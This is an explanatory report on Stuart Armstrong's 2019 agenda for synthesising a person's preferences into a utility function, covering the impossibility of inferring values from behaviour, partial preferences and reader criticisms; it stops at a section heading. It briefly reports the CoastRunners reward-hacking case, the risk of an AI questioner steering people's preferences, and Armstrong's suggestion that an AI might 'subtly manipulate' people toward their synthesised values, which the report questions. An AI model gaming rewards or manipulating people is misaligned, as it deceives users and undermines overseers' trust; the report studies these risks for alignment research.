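# What became of Stuart Armstrong's 2019 agenda for synthesising human preferences into a utility function

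## Why human preferences cannot be read off behaviour alone

Stuart Armstrong is a mathematician and philosopher who works on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people actually want. In June 2019, while at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, he posted "Research Agenda v0.9: Synthesising a human's preferences into a utility function". A utility function assigns every possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for more preferred outcomes. People do not have ready-made utility functions, because their preferences are incomplete, conflict with each other and change depending on how someone asks about them. Armstrong proposed a procedure for building a utility function from each person's preferences so that a powerful AI could act on it. By 2022 he had started a company, Aligned AI, around a different formulation of the problem. The agenda's page does not say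 that it was withdrawn, so it is unclear whether he abandoned the project or continued it under another name.

Armstrong had come to the subject from pure mathematics. A short profile of him by the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence lists an Oxford doctorate in geometry, work on how our own existence should affect our probability estimates, and a collaboration with the AI company DeepMind on systems that people can safely interrupt. Nick Bostrom had founded the Future of Humanity Institute in 2005 to study very large questions about the future of civilisation, at some distance from ordinary academic pressures. According to the institute's closing statement, Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy froze the institute's hiring and fundraising from 2020, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024.

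Much of the work appeared on web forums. The team behind LessWrong, a discussion site, opened the AI Alignment Forum as a sister site for technical research on 29 October 2018 (Habryka, 2018, *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum*). According to the forum's 2021 guide, *Welcome & FAQ!*, 50 to 100 members can post there without review. Every post also appears automatically on LessWrong, where a wider public can comment. The guide's rule of thumb is that anything a researcher would mention at a workshop, or to a colleague in the lab, is welcome, and it recommends instant publication and reader voting over the journal system. So a post on the forum is often a draft, and Armstrong's "v0.9" should be taken literally. An author who moves on from a draft has nothing to retract, so when the posts stop, that is weak evidence about what the author now thinks of them.

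### Learning values by watching

Programmers usually write a learning system's goal by hand as a reward function, which gives a score to each action in each situation, but it is easy to write the wrong one. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) mention the boat-racing game CoastRunners, in which an AI system never finished the course because it found a bug that gave it a high score for crashing round in circles. A similar error would be more serious in a system that plans cities.

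Inverse reinforcement learning infers what an agent wants from its behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and searches for behaviour that earns a lot of it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published early algorithms for the inverse method in 2000. An AI that only copies a person will struggle to do better than that person, but one that infers the person's goal can pursue it with more skill and in situations the person has never faced. A reward function is also usually a much shorter description of a task than a full account of how someone carries it out.

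Inferring preferences from behaviour requires a theory of how preferences lead to actions. The first methods assumed that people act optimally. A weaker assumption, noisy rationality, is that people choose each action with a probability proportional to the exponential of its value, so they mostly pick good options and make errors at random. But loss aversion, forgetfulness, false beliefs and inconsistency over time push people towards the same errors repeatedly, and a method that assumes random errors will mistake these for preferences. For example, it would infer that someone who gambles away the rent every month prefers not to pay rent.

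Other researchers had dealt with particular biases one at a time. Armstrong and his co-author Sören Mindermann asked more generally whether an observer with no prior knowledge of how irrational a person is could work out both the irrationality and what the person wants. They assumed, as the field usually does, that a reward function can represent what a person wants. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) later challenged that assumption, but the problem Armstrong and Mindermann found arises even if one accepts it.

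### One behaviour, three explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann model a person as a reward function R and a planner p. The reward function assigns a number between −1 and 1 to every action in every state. The planner turns R into behaviour, and it includes the person's skills, habits, biases and mistakes. Applying p to R gives a policy, p(R) = π, which specifies what the person would do in every state. The observer sees only π. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the best case for the observer, in which it already knows π perfectly, so further observation would add nothing. A pair (p, R) is "compatible" if it yields π.

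Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The one-line proof uses a planner that outputs the policy whatever reward function it is given. Similarly, if you know only the sum of two numbers, the first could be any number, because some second number will always give the right total.

A commenter on Armstrong's plain-language post about the result gave a good test case. Someone in the kitchen picks up a knife and can either make a sandwich or stab themselves in the gut. They make the sandwich. That choice is compatible with a rational planner whose reward function R gives the sandwich 1 and the stabbing 0, an anti-rational planner whose reward function is −R, and an indifferent planner whose reward is zero for everything.

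| Planner | Reward for sandwich | Reward for stabbing | Predicted choice | What an AI maximising this reward would favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: takes the action with the highest reward | 1 | 0 | Sandwich | Sandwich |
| Anti-rational: takes the action with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | Sandwich | Stabbing |
| Indifferent: makes the sandwich whatever the rewards | 0 | 0 | Sandwich | Nothing in particular |

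All three accounts predict the sandwich, and one can extend each to cover every other decision in the person's life. An AI meant to outperform the person would adopt the reward but not the planner, so two accounts that predict exactly the same human behaviour can imply completely different actions for the AI, as the last column shows.

Researchers already knew of milder ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning. Doubling every reward leaves the ranking of actions as it was, so that one is harmless. Another goes away if the observer can watch a fully rational agent in enough different environments. Ambiguity about an agent of unknown rationality survives any number of environments. Armstrong and Mindermann express the potential cost as regret, the gap between the return that the best policy for a reward function would earn and the return that the chosen policy earns:

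Reg(π, R) = V\*(R) − V(π, R)

Tom Everitt and colleagues proved that whatever policy an AI adopts, there is some reward function on which its regret is at least half of the worst possible. Observing someone's behaviour alone cannot rule out that this is their reward function.

### Why the simplest explanation does not help

Results like this, known as no-free-lunch theorems, can usually be worked around. For example, infinitely many curves pass through any handful of data points, but scientists manage well by preferring simple ones. An anti-rational sandwich-maker seems contrived, and Armstrong writes that he initially thought Occam's razor might rule it out.

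The paper measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a given object. Running p on R produces the policy, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. The odd pairs can all be built from the policy. The indifferent pair combines a planner that follows the policy whatever the reward with a reward of zero everywhere. The rational pair assigns a reward of 1 to whatever the policy does and 0 to anything else, and its planner chooses the action with the largest immediate reward. Under this pair, every mistake, including the lost rent, is exactly what the person wanted. The anti-rational pair negates both the planner and the reward of the rational pair. Each construction adds only a few lines of code to the policy, so the complexity of all three pairs is within a small constant of the minimum.

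Negating both parts of any pair (p, R) produces another pair that fits the same behaviour and is almost exactly as simple. This holds even if (p, R) is the right account of a person, with R their values and p their way of pursuing them. The pair (−p, −R) then gives the person exactly opposite values and an exactly inverted way of pursuing them. These proofs assume a "reasonable" programming language, because one could always design a language in which the right answer has a one-character name.

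Armstrong and Mindermann's argument also needs the right pair, meaning one that matches human judgements about when people are being irrational, to be more complex than the odd ones. They conjecture this but do not prove it. The right pair has to specify how far the person falls short of their own goals in each situation. In experiments on anchoring, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers shifted what they would pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The right pair must contain such figures, while for the three odd pairs the shortfall is either zero everywhere or the same constant everywhere. Human judgements of rationality also vary. Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and when Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky argued with their subjects about the rational answer to a well-known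 choice puzzle, some of the subjects changed their minds.

The paper's weakest step is from the claim that a sensible pair is complicated to the claim that it is more complicated than the behaviour it explains. If the brain worked by running something like a planner on something like a reward, the sensible pair might be the shortest description of the behaviour, and a search for simple explanations would find it first. A reviewer of an earlier draft raised a closely related worry in the 2018 peer reviews of *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* from NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that published the paper. The reviewer objected that the draft assumed the pattern of human bias to be complex even for someone who already knows the policy, then found the reply convincing and raised the score. The same reviewer thought that the no-free-lunch part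 added little to Everitt's theorem and that the simplicity result was the real contribution. Another reviewer complained that the draft made strong claims about human behaviour without experiments to support them.

The conjecture seems likely to be true, if only because centuries of work on rationality have produced no short recipe for inferring values from behaviour. But the mirror-image result does not depend on it. Even if the right pair were the simplest, its opposite would be only a couple of symbols longer, which is a very small difference to rely on when setting a powerful machine's goals.

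Changing the measure of simplicity does not obviously help. The indifferent planner still scores well when running time is counted along with program length, because it runs about as fast as the policy. Rohin Shah, who included Armstrong's post in a series on value learning, cautioned that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity and does not clearly extend to every technique that engineers use to penalise complicated models. He still took the proof as a sign that those techniques would fall short.

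In *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, Armstrong accepts that physicists can safely tolerate rival theories that no observation could separate, because if two theories will always make identical predictions, anyone who wants a prediction can use either. The philosopher Daniel Dennett recommends attributing beliefs and desires to people because it helps to predict them. But Armstrong argues in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* that someone building an aligned AI attributes preferences in order to satisfy them, and a simple account that predicts well may be useless or even harmful for that purpose.

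### Normative assumptions

Choosing between the pairs requires an assumption about what counts as a preference, which observation alone cannot supply. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption. They see their result as an instance of David Hume's point that no "ought" follows from an "is" without some further premise. They do not think the result makes the task hopeless. People routinely infer what others want and often agree in their conclusions. The theorem applies to people as much as to machines, so people must share assumptions that they did not get from observation.

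Some normative assumptions are easy to recognise once written out. Armstrong's post *Normative assumptions* starts with regret. When someone says "I shouldn't have done that", we generally take it that they wanted something else and planned badly. We also have views about which influences ought to matter. If a random number changes what a shopper will pay, everyone calls it a bias. If the shopper will pay less because the seller insulted them, opinions differ. If the insult came on a live broadcast, paying less looks rational. The shopper's behaviour is the same in each case, but we judge it differently depending on what we think a person can reasonably care about.

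Asking people what they want is also unreliable, because people lie and misjudge themselves. A database of statements marked true or false would not solve this, because the people marking them would have biases of their own.

The commenter who raised the sandwich example made a more practical objection. They argued that one sandwich is enough to rule out the anti-rational and indifferent accounts, and that a few more obvious constraints of that kind would rule out the rest. Armstrong agreed that any particular wrong reward function is easy to reject, but said the difficulty is how many there are. Many are simpler than the right one, and anyone who added enough information to exclude them all would in effect have written the right one by hand. The commenter was not persuaded and sketched a scoring rule to be fitted to a large set of labelled examples. Armstrong suspected that such constraints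 would look trickier as they became more explicit.

An appendix to the paper considers another source of information, what happens inside the agent's head. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, kings over tens. Only a pair of tens in Bob's hand could beat her, but he has been betting as if he had them. She calls. She may want the money and expect to win, having worked out the odds from the cards. Or she may want Bob and expect to lose, having judged his hand by his confident manner, and hope that losing will flatter him. Her call fits both explanations, even though the two reward functions are exact opposites in this hand. Someone who could read the procedure in Alice's head could tell them apart by seeing whether it estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. But they would need to know that the variable labelled "cards" refers to cards. Establishing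 what a mental or machine symbol refers to in the world is the old problem of symbol grounding, and here the symbols are in a human brain and have no labels.

In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), Armstrong traced the agenda back to the impossibility result and to the need to "dig a bit deeper" than behaviour. He told the sandwich commenter that the whole agenda was essentially a way of defining the missing assumptions, and that the process was long and complicated. He built on the assumption that a person's preferences lie in their own mental models, as small comparisons that he called partial preferences.

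## June 2019: the agenda step by step, and the objections to it

Armstrong's procedure starts with one person, H, at one moment. It collects that person's partial preferences and combines them into a single utility function, U_H. He wrote of "synthesising" U_H because he did not think anyone already had a finished set of values. Some moral philosophers believe there is a correct set of values to discover, but Armstrong noted that none had supplied a method for finding it, and he thought it dangerous to build an AI that relied on someone eventually doing so.

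In the Future of Life Institute interview, Armstrong divided the work into two parts, first identifying people's mental models and the preferences in them, then combining those preferences. Most readers had opinions about the second part because they could see how the preferences might fit together. Armstrong thought the first part was more important because it determines which preferences there are to combine. Other researchers hoped to avoid defining preferences, either by building limited systems that people could supervise or by trusting a proxy, such as whatever a philosopher would conclude after 500 years of thought in a closed room. Armstrong wanted to define everything explicitly, which he called "the hard way".

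### Why a utility function

Although people are very far from having utility functions, Armstrong aimed for one mainly for the sake of stability. Suppose a diner would swap chocolate mousse for cherry pie, cherry pie for maple pie, and maple pie for the mousse. A real diner soon notices the circle and stops, but where they stop depends on the order in which the dishes arrived. Armstrong expected people to iron out such inconsistencies as they gained more control over their own minds, because inconsistency makes them lose things they value. His early example was investment bankers, many of whom have become maximisers of expected money, within a certain range, through repeated exposure to investment decisions. He wanted to choose a utility function deliberately rather than let someone's preferences drift into one. Utility functions are also easier to transfer between agents or situations than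 other kinds of goal.

He argued that this choice gives up nothing in theory, because a utility function can represent almost any pattern of preference. For example, a strict rule-follower has a utility function that gives 1 to obeying all the rules and 0 to breaking any of them. But this flexibility weakens the argument from stability. Trading desserts in a circle for ever also maximises some utility function over whole histories, so insisting on a utility function prevents the waste only if a suitable one is chosen.

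One commenter was impressed by the agenda but doubted that a utility function was the right kind of object. Suppose an engineer wants a robot to be corrigible, meaning that it accepts correction from people, and has a detector that scores decision processes for corrigibility. A utility function scores states of the world, so the engineer has to add one function that identifies the decision process in a given state and another that converts the detector's score into utility. Each conversion can introduce errors, and the robot then searches for states that score well. The commenter also worried that embedded agency, the study of agents that are part of the world they reason about, might force researchers to drop utility functions altogether. They still accepted that some formal synthesis was necessary and that it might produce a utility function.

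*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* later developed a more philosophical version of this objection. Some human values may be incommensurable, meaning that they can't be measured on a common scale, but a utility function puts everything on one scale. Armstrong could partly accept this, because he wanted only an "adequate" U_H. Its exchange rates between values had to be acceptable to the person, but he did not assume that true rates existed.

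Another commenter asked what U_H would take as its input. Mathematical papers on the subject use a short list of possible states and actions, but nobody has such a list for the real world. Armstrong wrote in the agenda that U_H depends on the state of the world and the state of the person, including their histories, since people have preferences such as not speaking ill of the dead. That covers what people care about but not how a machine should describe it. The commenter suspected that human preferences would translate badly into any model precise enough to compute with. They added that an AI could not count on learning a better model later, because its utility function would be fixed from the start.

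### Finding preferences in mental models

A partial preference compares two situations along one axis and holds the rest fixed. Someone planning to see a film might prefer to bring a friend. Their mental model contains the film, themselves and the friend's presence or absence, and almost everything else could change without affecting the comparison. Wishing to be rich and not wanting to go down an alley for fear of muggers are also partial preferences. Each has a weight that reflects how strongly the person feels, and only the relative weights matter.

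Armstrong tried to make this precise in *Partial preferences and models*, one of many short posts he wrote as material for the agenda. He described each possible world by the values of many variables. A partial model has one set for the things being compared, another for the background, and a rule for combining an element of each set into a world. He later marked this version obsolete.

The claim that preferences exist in mental models is a normative assumption, as Armstrong said. Like looking inside Alice's head in the poker example, it gets around the impossibility result by relying on more than behaviour. Some versions of functionalism, the view that mental states are defined by the role they play, do not allow internal differences to matter in this way. In favour of the assumption, Armstrong pointed out that when people know they are lying about what they want, they know it because their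 words differ from what they are picturing to themselves.

Armstrong also told a story about evolution, which he described as inspiration rather than accurate history. In it, the first animals acted on instinct, like the baby turtles that crawl towards the light because the sea used to be brighter than the land. Later animals could plan, which required models of the world and preferences between outcomes, but evolution built those models piecemeal for particular situations. Humans then added norms, along with opinions about which preferences to have. If something like this is right, the brain has no central list of values to look up, and a researcher should expect to find contradictory fragments.

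### Working out what the symbols refer to

To use the preference "I wish I was rich", a machine must find which neural activity stands for "I" and "rich". Armstrong proposed to treat this problem of symbol grounding as a matter of prediction. If a pattern of firing predicts that a rabbit is nearby, or that the person is about to talk about rabbits, the machine can reasonably read it as "rabbit". If a pattern occurs only when the person is having sex, reading it as "hunger" is wrong.

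He did not think this required a full theory of meaning. Every concept has what he called a web of connotations, the other concepts that tend to go with it in ordinary life. Even without an exact definition, people can tell that a dark place with seats and a projector is much more of a cinema than an empty patch of the Sahara at noon. Since partial preferences mostly concern ordinary life, it rarely matters which of two closely correlated concepts a symbol picks out. The web also helps when a concept stops making sense. Someone who likes "natural" products usually thinks of them as healthy, traditional and non-polluting, and those ideas are easier to apply in a strange future than "natural" is.

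A brain contains so many possible variables that a researcher who can define them freely will always find one that happens to correlate with rabbits. Armstrong called this symbol grounding overfitting, and he wanted limits on how complicated the internal variables could be. He was also unsure how to treat gut reactions. People are glad to have an instinctive fear of fire, but many who fear flying would like to lose that fear, and someone on a roller coaster wants to be a little frightened.

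A commenter pointed out that the AI's own symbols need grounding too, because even a perfect reading of the human brain is useless to a machine whose internal concepts don't connect properly with the world. And if researchers could ground both sets of symbols, why not find the AI's concept for "human values" and skip the partial preferences? Armstrong's position in a later discussion suggests an answer. He held that "what humans want" doesn't refer to anything definite without a normative assumption.

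The fullest criticism came in a separate post, *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*, from a researcher very sympathetic to the project. The critic thought that nobody yet knew the basic facts about value learning, equivalent to what engineers learn about steel, concrete and water before they design a dam. For example, human values appear only at a certain level of description, more abstract than biology and less abstract than population statistics. An AI rewarded only for accurate prediction will tend towards more detailed descriptions, which could change what a preference implies. Someone who wants to be "healthy" might be happy to become a cyborg, but an organ-by-organ description of the same preference would rule that out.

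A reader of that post replied that an AI could express human values in low-level terms, and that the remaining difficulty was generalisation, which everyone in machine learning was already working on. The critic answered that training data never determine how to generalise beyond them, and that an algorithm that generalises as humans do does so because somebody supplied the information it needs. This is close to Armstrong's argument for normative assumptions. It also applies to his procedure, since a machine cannot learn from prediction alone which level of description to use when it looks for preferences in a brain.

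A related comment questioned whether U_H could be right or wrong at all. The commenter argued that people consist of atoms, and that atoms have no preferences until someone chooses a coarser description of them. U_H is therefore part of the AI's model of the person, and once a designer has chosen the model and the procedure, there are no further "actual preferences" to check the answer against. Armstrong agreed, and said that this was one reason he wrote of synthesising U_H rather than learning it. The commenter found the idea liberating but thought it would be a public relations problem to tell people that they have no real preferences and that the AI will learn "something adequate". A reply suggested the gentler wording that people have no *consistent* preferences, so the AI looks for a good approximation that covers the contradictions. In practice, nobody can measure the error in U_H directly,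 so the only test is whether the person, or the designers, would find the results acceptable.

### Asking questions without creating the answers

A person has only one or two mental models in mind at any moment, and watching them for a few more hours does not reveal nearly enough others. Asking questions can reveal more, but a question can also create the preference it is meant to uncover, and a long conversation can create extreme ones. The risk is greater if the AI asking the questions is also trying to score highly on the resulting utility function, because it can then steer people towards preferences that are easy to satisfy. Armstrong thought he could remove this incentive and was working separately on how to do so.

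He therefore defined a person's preferences at a given time to include the answers they would give to one-step hypotheticals. These could include prompts such as "Imagine that you and your family are in space", but not lengthy descriptions that could sway the listener. Most of these questions would never be asked. U_H would be based on millions of hypothetical answers that a machine with a perfect model of the person's brain could work out.

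Armstrong wanted to separate simple answers, which come from a single model, from composites of many partial preferences. Some short questions produce composites. In *Simple and composite partial preferences*, he considers whether he would trade a firefighter's life for a relic from the burning cathedral of Notre-Dame. He reflects that firefighters accept such risks as part of their job, but are probably young and have many years to lose. He also considers that millions of people might enjoy the relic, though they would enjoy the cathedral without it. He decides against saving it, but adds that a lower risk or a more treasured object would change his mind.

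Conditional preferences could undermine the restriction on long questions. If "when I hear a convincing argument for something, I want to prefer it" counted without limit, so would anything a clever speaker could talk the person into. Armstrong would accept a conditional preference only if its condition could be met by a short stream of information that is unlikely to manipulate anyone.

He also gave less weight to answers about extreme situations, such as heaven and hell or a world with conscious plants, and added a slight penalty for ending up in situations where it is unclear what the person would want. In the interview he gave the example of a people bred to want slavery very strongly without enjoying it. Most of our intuitions about slavery assume that slaves are coerced and would rather be free, and in this case those intuitions conflict. He saw human values as contradictory, changeable,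 manipulable and underdefined, but considered only the last difficulty really hard, because in a truly new situation the person has no preference to find. He did not object to a transformed future in itself, and he counted the world of *Star Trek* as normal because its writers had to tell stories that present-day viewers would understand.

The critic who made the dam analogy suspected that much of the difficulty was hidden in this step. The AI has to extract both an answer and the model behind it, which may already require a general ability to interpret people as agents with beliefs and desires. If so, the procedure would depend from its first step on a skill it was meant to help define.

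### Generalising the fragments and adding them up

Preferences about particular films and alleys don't cover most possible worlds, so a U_H that only fitted those fragments exactly would be useless. Armstrong's next step is to group similar partial preferences and extend each group to every possible world. A fear of mugging might become a dislike of pain, violence and theft anywhere, though this would still be only one part of what the person wants. He thought that standard machine learning could already do this grouping and extension, "with all the usual current problems".

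A commenter did not see how to do this. They valued the existence of positive conscious experiences but could not determine whether an arbitrary physical system contains a mind that is having one, which they thought was a very hard philosophical problem. People make progress on such problems by philosophical reasoning, which nobody understands well enough to program. Armstrong replied that the difficulty belonged in the earlier step of symbol grounding, and agreed that machine learning could not yet handle it "at all". He also wondered whether partial preferences needed to cover every world before being combined.

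This reply relies heavily on symbol grounding, and it moves the question to that step without making it any easier. Armstrong could treat symbol grounding as manageable because partial preferences concern ordinary life, where a rough web of connotations is enough. Deciding whether an unfamiliar machine is conscious is far from ordinary life, and the connotations of "conscious" that usually occur together no longer do so there.

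The generalised preferences then need a common scale, because utility functions have no natural unit. If you multiply every number in one by ten, it still ranks all outcomes in the same order. Armstrong had found no way of choosing the scale that had all the mathematical properties he wanted, but he considered several acceptable. At the time of the interview he was using mean-max normalisation, in which the average outcome gets 0 and the best possible outcome gets 1. For a preference U_i and a world x, this gives:

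Û_i(x) = (U_i(x) − average of U_i) / (maximum of U_i − average of U_i)

Each normalised preference is then multiplied by its weight w_i and added to the others:

U_H(x) = w_1·Û_1(x) + w_2·Û_2(x) + …

Here is an example with numbers invented for this report. Someone has a free Saturday and can either rest or help a friend move house. Their preference for resting has a weight of 3 and their preference for helping has a weight of 2. Each plan scores 1 on the matching preference and 0 on the other. U_H is therefore 3 × 1 + 2 × 0 = 3 for resting and 3 × 0 + 2 × 1 = 2 for helping, so resting ranks higher.

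Armstrong expected the sum to produce compromises, because few human preferences are exact opposites. An altruist with murderous urges could do charity work and play aggressive games online. On the Saturday in the example, the person might carry boxes in the morning and sleep in the afternoon. If that scores 0.6 for rest and 0.9 for helping, it totals 1.8 + 1.8 = 3.6, more than either original plan. But if a half-day of each scores only 0.5 on both preferences, the total is 2.5, and resting all day scores highest under U_H. So the sum produces a compromise only when one plan can satisfy both preferences fairly well. Armstrong later wrote in *Toy model piece 5: combining partial preferences* that normalising, weighting and adding "fails" on a short list of preferences.

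### Preferences about oneself

Some preferences concern the kind of person someone is. Armstrong, for example, wants to understand black holes himself, and a world full of physicists would not satisfy that preference. He thought such identity preferences were more fragile than preferences about the world, because simply adding preferences together might sacrifice an identity preference completely for a gain elsewhere.

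His default was to combine them with a smooth minimum, a function that stays close to the lowest of its inputs. One common formula for two inputs a and b is −(1/k)·ln(e^(−ka) + e^(−kb)), where a larger k brings the result closer to the true minimum. For example, someone who wants to be both honest and loyal might score 0.9 for honesty and 0.1 for loyalty in one future, and 0.5 for each in another. Both futures have the same total, but with k = 10 the smooth minimum is about 0.10 for the first and 0.43 for the second, so it strongly favours the future in which neither trait scores very low.

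Unlike a sum, the smooth minimum needs a zero point for each preference, and Armstrong suggested using the person's idea of the status quo. *Relative exchange rate between preferences* moved towards a more general solution. The AI would look for a formula for how much of one preference the person would trade for another, smoothing out noise in individual answers and extending the general trend to new situations. Moral principles that the person regards as universal would limit the trades. The person's own exchange rate therefore takes precedence over the sum and the smooth minimum, which are starting points.

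### Letting people's views about their preferences change the result

People also have meta-preferences. Someone who rests every weekend may wish they were more generous. In Armstrong's procedure, that wish raises or lowers the weights of lower-level preferences. Suppose "be more generous" doubles the weight of helping the friend, from 2 to 4. With no compromise available, resting still scores 3 but helping now scores 4, so the person helps. If a weaker wish raised the weight only to 2.4, the person would still rest. Armstrong wanted this result too, because he thought a vague desire to live up to some formal standard should not automatically override a strong love for a particular person.

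The agenda distinguishes six kinds of preference, which enter the procedure at different points.

| Kind of preference | Example | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| About the world | GDP should rise | Add it to the others by weight |
| About one's own identity | I want to understand black holes | Combine it more cautiously, by default with a smooth minimum |
| About which preferences to have | I want to be more generous | Use it to raise or lower other weights |
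| About the synthesis itself | Give simple preferences extra weight | Use it to change how the lower levels combine |
| Self-referential | Penalise all simple meta-preferences | Left unsolved |
| About the outcome as a whole | The result must not be a disaster in disguise | Use it to design and check the procedure |

Each meta-preference may refer only to preferences below it, to prevent circular reasoning. For example, "I want a simple moral system" is a simple idea, so a rule that favoured simple ideas could keep reinforcing it. For a similar reason, people may ask for simple preferences to get more weight but may not demand that U_H be simple. The defaults guarantee that the procedure reaches an answer, even for someone who has never thought about how to combine their preferences.

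The synthesised utility function, U_H, would correct a person's mistakes about facts but not their morals. If someone wants to date a particular person because they wrongly believe it will make them happy and respected, the AI would count their desire for happiness and respect, and so steer them away from the relationship. If someone is cruel, U_H would reflect that cruelty. The agenda leaves open how to combine different people's utility functions. In *Combining individual preference utility functions*, Armstrong considers weighting and adding them, but notes the difficulty that many people have preferences about how others live, including which religious or cultural beliefs they hold.

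Several readers distrusted the role of meta-preferences. The critic thought that people often say things about how to reason that would be disastrous if anyone acted on them, so each extra layer of such reasoning made the AI less trustworthy. The critic also thought the procedure needed this layer only because it had no single explicit model of the person to provide consistency, and relied on many separate answers, each given without memory of the others.

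A reader of an earlier sketch of the synthesis had raised a different worry. The reader was unsure whether there are objective moral truths. If there are, a scheme built on each person's existing meta-preferences might lock in the wrong values before anyone had worked out how to do moral philosophy properly. The reader would worry less about the meta-preferences of a philosopher such as William MacAskill, but then the AI would have to learn how MacAskill does philosophy, which seemed just as hard. Armstrong replied that the system would probably produce something MacAskill could see the point of but would find rather ad hoc. When people's meta-preferences were poor, he would give more weight to their ordinary preferences. He was willing to defer to a moral theory that someone could define and support, but thought one was unlikely to appear.

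He was also wary of letting people idealise themselves without limit. Many philosophers aim for reflective equilibrium, in which someone revises their principles and judgements until these are consistent. Armstrong objected that it is easy for very simple or empty preferences to be consistent, so the process may discard most of what a person values. He imagined wanting to be more compassionate and becoming someone who wants to be more compassionate still. After enough rounds he values insects, then rocks, as much as humans, and finally removes the humans because they damage mountains. Each version of him approves of the next, but the original would be horrified. His remedy was to tie every stage to the person's starting preferences.

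The procedure could not satisfy one preference: almost everyone has some desire to reject any values that a machine assigns to them. Armstrong suggested involving people in constructing U_H so that they would accept it more readily. He added that if the designers were confident that U_H was safe, they might want the AI to "subtly manipulate" people towards it. A commenter asked why the AI should not just let people rebel and change their U_H, since anyone who discovered the manipulation would trust the machine less. Manipulating people also fits badly with the earlier steps, in which Armstrong took great care to stop the AI from influencing the preferences it was learning.

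### Would a poor approximation still be safe?

No real machine could compute U_H, with its millions of imagined answers, so Armstrong distinguished it from V_H, the approximation an AI could compute. He accepted that the two would probably differ a great deal by any formal measure, but argued that V_H could still be very good at avoiding terrible outcomes.

An AI might notice that people dislike pain and that relationships can be painful, and so end all meaningful human contact. But anyone can see that most people's preferences do not support total loneliness, so a much more intelligent AI would see it too and avoid that outcome. Armstrong found it hard to think of a disaster that people would clearly recognise as contrary to U_H but a smart AI would not. A world in which the AI maximised V_H should therefore still rank highly according to U_H, though he warned that such arguments need care.

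A commenter had understood that the designers would build a procedure for synthesising preferences, run it, and give the resulting utility function to a separate AI. The commenter objected that, if so, the AI's intelligence would be no evidence that the procedure had worked. A highly intelligent AI might understand that people hate loneliness and still enforce loneliness because its utility function favoured it. Armstrong replied that the argument was about approximating an ideal that the designers had already defined. The commenter accepted that this made sense if the ideal was a good definition of human preferences, then asked how to make an AI aim for that ideal and how anyone could be confident that it captured what people care about. Armstrong answered the first question by saying that the designers would give the AI a grounding for its symbols, a definition and some valid ways of approximating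 it. He answered the second by pointing to the agenda's protections against disaster, and said that both questions needed more research.

The argument therefore works only for an AI that treats V_H as an estimate of U_H and keeps using its intelligence to improve it, not for one that maximises a fixed and flawed V_H. It also assumes that the first three steps have succeeded, since the AI needs a grounded definition of U_H before it can approximate U_H. It covers only disasters that people would recognise as such, although Armstrong thought the cautious way he had constructed U_H made other kinds unlikely.

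He had two further safeguards within those limits. Very general preferences, such as "don't kill everyone", go into the synthesis with everything else and pull it away from the worst results. Designers could also check the finished U_H against a short list of criteria, or appoint a "last judge" to do so. He expected small changes in the procedure to alter the outcome without ruining it, and he treated this as a test of the whole method. For example, someone torn roughly evenly between maximising total happiness and maximising average happiness cannot say whether the split is 50–50 or 45–55. A powerful AI might build very different futures from those two weightings, and if one future were a catastrophe by the person's own standards, something would be wrong with the approach.

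### What Armstrong expected from the agenda

He gave a "10+%" chance that a safe AI could be developed by this route, and a 95% chance that some of the ideas would be very useful for other alignment methods. The second forecast is much easier to meet, because even a method that completely failed to build U_H could fulfil it by helping researchers understand where other methods go wrong.

Armstrong gave examples of how this might happen. Designers who rely on people's statements or choices usually patch known errors one by one until they can think of no more, though others may remain. If they record why each exception is an exception, namely that the person's words or choices differ from that person's mental model, an AI is more likely to recognise new ones. Even an AI designed to have little impact needs to know some human preferences, because a nuclear war and a small orange light both have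 endless physical consequences, and only human concerns make the war the larger event. Armstrong observed that Hitler, Gandhi and the comic-book villain Thanos would all agree that the war is larger, so such an AI would need only the preferences that nearly everyone shares.

Armstrong called the remaining gaps "implementation holes" and saw "no large conceptual holes". He thought the result might still be good if a machine-learning system had to guess its way through one unfinished step, but that a mistake in the basic concept could not be repaired. He immediately qualified this by noting that the organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference could have said the same about their plan to make major progress on artificial intelligence in one summer. The remaining work was to make the vague parts clear, then mathematically rigorous, and then to turn them into code for testing.

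Some readers thought this was the wrong kind of work. The critic compared the agenda to early image recognition, in which researchers spent years designing features by hand before larger models with more computing power did better with almost none. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, had called this pattern "the bitter lesson" in a 2019 essay. When the interviewer raised it, Armstrong answered that researchers can tell whether a program has won a game or labelled a picture correctly, so they can let the computer find its own method and check the results. There is no such check for human values, he said, because anyone who could write one would already have solved the problem. His hand-made rules, such as the rule against oversimplifying, were meant to exclude disasters that more data would not. He is right that the check is missing, but its absence also makes it hard to tell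 whether his own rules are good.

Another commenter doubted that anyone needed to extract human preferences. The commenter argued that a language model that could imitate a person's inner monologue could simulate a team of researchers, who would then solve AI safety without time pressure. Their preferences would not need to be more stable than those of living researchers. After Armstrong posted that the agenda was starting to seem "somewhat inevitable" to him, a reader argued that a superintelligent AI would learn what people want without an explicit theory, just as it would learn everything else. Armstrong agreed that such an AI could learn what people say they want or what they would approve of on reflection, but said it would still need a normative assumption to choose between the two.

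By the time the interview came out on 17 September 2019, Armstrong was describing version 0.9 as a prerelease that he meant to refine using readers' criticism before publishing version 1. He was also less sure about the conceptual holes. Two problems worried him most. People would reject whatever values the machine assigned to them, and they would want to keep improving morally, which he could not satisfactorily distinguish from letting their values drift at random. He said of the second problem that there was "a large hole in there".

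## Late 2019 to mid-2020: attempts to make the construction precise

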